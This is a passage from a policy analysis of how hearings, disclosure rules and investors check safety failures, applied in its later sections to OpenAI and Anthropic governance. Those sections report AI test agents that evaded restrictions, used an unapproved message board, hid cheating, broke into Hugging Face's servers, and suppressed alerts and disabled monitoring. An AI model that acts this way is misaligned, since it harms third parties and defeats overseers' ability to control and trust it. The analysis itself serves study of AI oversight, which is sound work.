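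Even this modest effect is uncertain. One alternative calculation suggested that the share was 1.5 points lower, on average, in the years after a hearing, while another found no substantial effect. Among other tools, instructions in appropriations reports had no clear effect, and most of the laws and presidential orders on the subject produced no visible decline. The best period began after President Obama ordered each agency in 2009 to name an official accountable for improper payments and Congress passed a new law in 2010. The average rate fell from about 5 percent to 3.75 percent by 2013 but later rose. Naming one official directly addresses Bovens's problem of many hands, but several changes came at once, so nobody can tell which helped.

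Feinstein's findings and those of Ban and Hill can both be right, because Feinstein counts problems while Ban and Hill measure their size. Suppose an audit of a state chemical plant lists ten faults, and a hearing prompts the agency to fix two that it would otherwise have left alone. Feinstein's method would show that the hearing prevented a fifth of the faults from recurring. But if the two faults were a missing warning sign and an outdated manual, the chance of an explosion has hardly changed, and a measure like Ban and Hill's would show almost no improvement.

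The problems also differ in how much control an agency head has over them. The head can order staff to finish a late computer system, but improper payments arise in a huge number of separate transactions and depend partly on the paperwork and honesty of doctors, contractors and people claiming benefits. Hearings on safety are therefore likely to work best when the remedy is a single decision, like Cheney's order to take the SRAM-A missile off alert bombers, and worst when many people have to change their daily work.

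Feinstein also identified one reason some problems never get a hearing. A committee that likes a program may not investigate its faults, because exposing them could lead the rest of Congress to change the program. Feinstein therefore recommends letting several committees oversee the same agency. The history of the weapons plants supports this, since their first overseers in Congress also promoted them.

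### Mine safety in the annual report

After the explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, Congress added a mine safety rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. Section 1503 requires mining companies that file reports with the SEC to include their safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths. A company must also tell investors within four business days if an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which requires miners to leave the affected area immediately.

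The federal mine regulator already published these records, so the rule made them easier for investors to notice but revealed little new information. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used this to isolate the effect of putting the records in a financial report. It compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not.

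Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, summarizes the results for 151 companies that had to comply with the disclosure rule. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13 percent. Productivity also fell, which makes it more likely that the improvement was real, since a company that only hid its injuries would have had no reason to mine more slowly. The rule also doesn't require companies to disclose nonfatal injuries, so it gave them little new reason to hide those injuries.

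It is less obvious why managers would respond when public facts are republished. Investors may not have been checking the regulator's records. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39 percent when it disclosed an imminent danger order. For a company worth $5 billion, that is nearly $20 million, far more than a year of fines at Upper Big Branch. Senior executives may also have paid more attention to the violations once they had to report them to shareholders.

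The rule may not have caused all of the improvement, because it became law three months after the explosion, when federal inspectors were also putting more pressure on mines with bad records. If inspectors gave more attention to mines owned by large listed companies than to others, some of the improvement would have happened without the rule.

Both channels contributed, because Congress wrote the disclosure rule and investors were the audience for the disclosures. The 2008 settlement with Massey's shareholders had also required a yearly safety report, but Massey left out the important information. Section 1503 specifies what a company must disclose and also applies to its listed competitors, so investors can compare them.

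### Listed and unlisted polluters

Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, found that independent private companies in the United States emitted about a third less greenhouse gas than listed companies between 2007 and 2016, after adjusting for industry, state, size and debt. One might expect listed companies to do less harm if investors' attention makes mines safer. Companies backed by private equity funds emitted about as much as listed ones. The independent companies were also less likely to face penalties from the EPA, although this result was weaker when they matched each private company with a similar listed one.

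Shive and Forster chose greenhouse gases because the company that emits them bears almost none of the harm. They cite a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that shareholders who each own a tiny part of a company feel little responsibility for what it does. Someone who owns a whole factory may feel more. The theory would also fit the rise in safety violations that Chen and Wittry describe at coal mines whose ownership became more dispersed.

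The figure of one-third is only approximate. When Shive and Forster compared individual plants instead of whole companies, the gap was about 8 percent in their broader dataset and 77 percent among the largest emitters. Before they adjusted for industry and other differences, independent companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed ones. The independents were also a small and varied group that included customer-owned energy cooperatives and a company whose owners are mostly farmers, so the results may not apply to an ordinary family firm.

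Among listed companies, those with larger boards and more mutual fund ownership emitted less. Closer oversight might reduce pollution, or mutual funds might prefer to buy cleaner companies.

The mine study and the pollution study are consistent with each other. A company that lists its stock has to disclose more, but it also gets scattered owners and pressure to meet quarterly profit targets. Section 1503 added to the required disclosure without changing the ownership or the pressure. Listing may therefore make a company more careless overall, even though one of the duties that comes with it makes the company safer.

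### From broken rules to disasters

These studies are better evidence about repair than about detection. Feinstein starts counting after an auditor or newspaper has published a criticism, and Konisky and Teodoro count violations that a regulator has already recorded. Neither study shows when insiders first knew of a problem, so neither can be used to calculate a lead time.

Whether fewer routine violations mean a lower risk of disaster depends on how the disaster would happen. Federal inspectors had repeatedly cited the coal dust hazard at Upper Big Branch, and health inspectors had recorded dripping pipes at Blue Bell. When the danger comes from breaking a known rule, reducing violations should also reduce the risk, though these studies cannot show by how much.

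In other cases the rules allowed the danger, or the people applying them had accepted it. NASA's managers had classed O-ring erosion as acceptable, and the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. A study that compared recorded violations could have rated both programs as safe.

Injury rates can be misleading in the same way. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. Handrails and gloves can reduce falls and cuts, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing with flammable liquid, which is how the explosion began.

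## How have the two channels worked on the companies building frontier AI?

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw that AI agents were getting around restrictions the company had placed on them. About six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. Neither Congress nor OpenAI's investors are known to have raised the danger between the two events.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Private investors fund both companies, so Congress can't restrain them by cutting their budgets. Both also have unusual structures that let someone other than the investors choose most or all of the directors.

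### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and had a duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Microsoft invested about $13 billion without getting a vote on the board.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They needed nobody's permission, and Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. But they gave no examples, and within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many employees had also been about to sell stock at a company valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the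 four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those three, said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not concern about product safety. Both accounts could be right, because directors who can't rely on the chief executive can't judge whether the company is safe, even if they know of no particular danger. But a complaint about candor doesn't count as an early warning, because it doesn't identify a fault that anyone could repair.

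The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make his removal last. Paul Kruse kept both his jobs at Blue Bell by threatening to resign as chief executive, and at OpenAI nearly the whole staff made a similar threat. An AI company that loses its researchers may have little left to govern, unlike a mining company, which still owns its mine if its managers leave.

### Conditions from two attorneys general

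State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California had a say when OpenAI wanted to restructure. In December 2024 the company proposed to reduce the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with them. The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance the owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the stock, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the directors.

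The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring plan, on conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops its models, and can require changes or halt a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of the board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

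Directors who followed the rule about profits would buy the $300 million safeguard that shareholders in the earlier example would refuse. But at the start every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the two boards had almost the same members. The committee also depends on OpenAI's managers to tell it what the models are doing.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

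Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its founders thought this was not enough because the legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholder and public interests, and they must own at least 2 percent of the stock or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

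The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell stock to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how five classes of stock divide the votes:

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders can vote on |
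|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, with one vote a share |
| N | Mostly business partners | Almost nothing |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, including the other directors, with 50.1 percent of the votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

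Only Class A shares are for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Class A holders will have at most 49.9 percent of the general votes, so even if they all voted together, they would lose to the founders. They could not elect any directors without the founders' support.

The Trust has more power than any outside shareholder, because the directors it elects could dismiss the chief executive. But the 2023 design included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything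 stockholders disliked.

The power to overrule the Trust now seems to lie mainly with insiders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. This protects the Trust from investors who want faster profits, but less so from the managers it is supposed to check. Employees might side with the trustees in a dispute about safety, although OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

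*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the best argument for the arrangement, which is that it could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns. The drawback is that a small group decides what level of safety is enough.

### What investors learn about catastrophe

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some of its people share the concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that models might take large-scale harmful actions without human involvement. It also acknowledges that Claude writes much of its code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model that behaved badly inside the company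 could undermine the work meant to catch it.

The company adds that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If so, compulsory insurance, one of Shavell's remedies, could cover only part of the damage. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, which would cover the hypothetical $100 billion accident discussed earlier. But it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so victims might have to compete with other creditors.

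Readers disagree about how frank these warnings are. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal business. The disagreement may be about emphasis, since a reader could see extinction mentioned in the text and still come away thinking mostly about competition and chips.

A stronger criticism is that such warnings don't commit the company to anything. Anthropic can tell investors that a model might escape its control and then train that model anyway. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) makes the related objection that the company counts harms only insofar as they might cost its shareholders money. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. It would have to cover,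 for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

The usual reply is that a company must tell the truth in its disclosures. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought the stock can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sold the stock can also be liable unless they took reasonable care. This rule is stricter than the one for most statements to investors.

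Both sides are partly right, because liability gives executives a reason to describe a danger accurately but no direct reason to reduce it. A long list of warnings also protects the company, since investors will find it hard to claim later that they weren't warned. The law compensates people for losses on their stock, which would matter little after the worst outcomes Anthropic describes.

### A safety threshold in a stock filing

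The filing did disclose one specific danger before any known harm. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company can reach that threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, AI plausibly accounts for much of the speed-up, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and notice problems.

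Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of what Anthropic told investors:

| Filed in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| November 2 | It had in the past failed to recognize such an acceleration until afterward, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
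| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build |

On November 2, Anthropic changed its wording to tell investors that it had already missed an acceleration once, not just that it might miss one. Its lawyers may have insisted on the change, and had good reason to, because Google's parent company had been sued over wording similar to the earlier version.

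Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If that is right, a stock filing made public an important decision that the company had not yet reported in its safety publications.

Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's assessment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of the company's August risk report and calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. At that rate, a year of work would produce about 11 days less progress than the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. But the November decision rested on forecasts, and METR could not publish such forecasts because Anthropic redacted confidential information that it said could help other AI developers.

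Anthropic plans to respond by recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behavior by people or models, and testing its safeguards more rigorously. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. Investors therefore know that the company has met its threshold, but they can't make it slow down.

### The Hugging Face break-in

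In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, without some of the safeguards it uses for customers, and the agents were looking for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets, and nobody was hurt.

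OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what its staff knew. In late May, one team noticed agents using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet without permission. The security team opened an investigation on July 5, after the agents had caused an outage, but its leaders did not know how significant the message board was. They repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests. As at General Motors, people in different parts of the company each knew part of the explanation.

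Executives may also have had a more direct warning. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, saying OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. This resembles the schedule pressure at NASA, although the account comes from the employees and from messages the newspaper saw.

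The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face noticed and stopped them. On July 16 it told the public about the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible. An alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19. The company connected its agents to the attack the next day and announced its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI later found that its monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. OpenAI already used such monitoring on much of its other work, so extending it to these tests would have been much easier than building a seawall at Fukushima.

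### When outsiders acted

The table measures each step from July 11, the day the agents broke in:

| Who acted | First known step | Date in 2026 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, the victim | Announced the attack | July 16 | Minus 5 days |
| The board's safety committee | Overseeing OpenAI's review | By July 21 | Minus 10 days |
| Outside evaluators | Published an investigation | August 26 | Minus 46 days |
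| House members | Sent letters to OpenAI | August | Minus 21 to 51 days |
| Senator Josh Hawley | Opened an inquiry | September 10 | Minus 61 days |
| A nonprofit | Sued OpenAI | September 29 | Minus 80 days |
| California | Sued OpenAI | November 16 | Minus 128 days |

The board's committee acted quickly once the attack was known. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that the committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on new controls. But the committee's best-known power, to halt a release, did not apply to this danger, because the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee could also have asked for changes to internal testing if someone had told it in May what the agents were doing. OpenAI has not published what the committee knew before the attack.

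Investors were even less visible. OpenAI's stock was not publicly traded, so it had no market price that could fall, and no investor appears to have sued over the break-in by early December. Marcus thinks the directors should be liable if they fail to replace the management. But if the employees' emails to executives never reached the board, the directors would have the same defense that succeeded at General Motors. That defense would be harder to use after a second attack, because the directors now know about the first.

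The outside evaluators worked faster than any court or committee. By July 29, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, were examining the agents' behavior, and they published their findings four weeks later. They had access because OpenAI invited them. An evaluator that depends on an invitation cannot look for a problem the company has not yet admitted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

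OpenAI made its main changes before any committee held a hearing. It locked away the model, paused part of its training, put its largest planned training run on hold, and began requiring monitoring of tests like the one that had gone wrong. These steps delayed its work and cost it money. But OpenAI took them after worldwide publicity, so they don't show that it would have acted as firmly on a private warning, and the employees' emails suggest it would not have.

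### Congress without a budget to cut

ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the breach. Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on homeland security, thought OpenAI was reckless to continue testing after it detected the behavior. He sent the company 16 questions to answer by October 1, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

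The subcommittee invited Altman to its September 30 hearing, but he declined. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 had joined the message board, and that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The evidence was useful, but most of it came from an investigation that METR had already published.

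An agency head could hardly decline a request from Congress, because Congress could refuse to fund further tests and GAO could demand the records. Congress has neither power over a company funded by customers and investors. It can still subpoena a chief executive, but enforcing a subpoena takes time.

The government buys AI, so Congress could attach safety conditions to its purchases. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, but that equals about 1.5 percent of the roughly $13 billion the company took in that year. A company could give up so small a share of its revenue more easily than an agency could give up its appropriation.

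Congress can pass a law, and Hawley wanted one that would make AI companies pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing negligence and consumer protection laws might apply, but that a clear statute would be better. He suggested holding companies liable regardless of fault when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Other senators worried about falling behind China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said lawmakers were "between a rock and a hard place", while Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents operate unchecked.

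Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that nobody in government knew how many such incidents there had been. In California, Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on the day of the hearing. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state therefore seems to have learned more through its subpoena than the Senate subcommittee did through its invitation.

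California had also gone further than Congress in requiring reports. Under a 2025 state law, large AI developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, but it also counts some kinds of deception by a model. Many of the 80 incidents may not have met that definition.

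Employees remain an important source of warnings, but they have no inspector general to go to. By October 9, OpenAI had fired members of its safety team who had been involved in investigating the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissals, and OpenAI replied publicly and in a staff memo. The firings may have been justified, but they could still make other employees more reluctant to speak up.

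### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed the first suit over the attack, accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, rather than damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit."

Bonta, the attorney general who had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, sued both the Foundation and the company on November 16. He alleged that OpenAI had endangered the public and misled it about safety, and he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint describes models that cheat, hide their misbehavior and attack third parties (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied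 that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had been open about what went wrong.

That reply may be fair to OpenAI, but it is not reassuring. If other labs have the same problem, a court order against one lab leaves most of the danger in place.

The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, as well as the profits from the alleged conduct. If a judge counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties for both defendants could reach $400,000. If the judge counted each person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the penalties could reach $5 billion. The most useful remedy for safety would be an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests, because a judge could enforce it after public attention had faded. Massey's 2008 settlement suggests that somebody would also need to check whether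 the company obeys the order.

Two days after California sued, OpenAI described its new safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and has concluded that isolating test computers is not enough to contain its most capable models. The announcement probably took longer than two days to prepare, so the suit is unlikely to have caused the changes. The problem was also not fully solved. According to Boone, OpenAI had reported in October that AI agents running inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

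### Would a state AI project be better watched?

Some people want the government to build the most powerful AI or take control of the companies that build it. According to Nolan, Anthropic mentions possible nationalization to investors as a political risk. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

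Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state control in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to become decisive in war and argues that such power should sit within a government chain of command, restrained by courts and elected officials. He trusts institutions that have lasted more than two centuries over the chief executive of a startup. OpenAI's recent history gives this argument some support. Its board dismissed the chief executive but could not keep him from returning, and he could turn down an invitation from the Senate.

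Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, reached the opposite conclusion in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They object mainly that a single project would concentrate power, because no rival of similar strength could check it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar add that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove that need. If so, a state project might strengthen the people Congress is supposed to restrain. In a state project or a private company, replacing people with AI would also remove potential whistleblowers, and whistleblowers raised several of the alarms described in earlier sections.

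Congress had little oversight of the Manhattan Project. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime spending, asked about Hanford, a huge plant under construction in Washington state. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to drop the matter, and he agreed. The project cost about $2 billion, and the War Department told only a few leaders of Congress what the money was for. The secrecy was defensible in wartime, and supporters of a state AI project would probably want much of it again to keep the technology from China.

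A state project would give Congress the tools it lacked in September 2026, including annual budgets and access to records. But Congress had those tools at the nuclear weapons plants and still took seven years after GAO's 1981 report to create a safety board. Both that board and the inspectors general have since grown weaker. If private contractors ran the project, they would probably ask for the same protection from liability that Rockwell and DuPont had, and their shareholders would have as little reason to watch them.

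The commission that proposed the project also recommended giving the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts. That would help companies plan data centers, but it would give Congress fewer chances to refuse funding.
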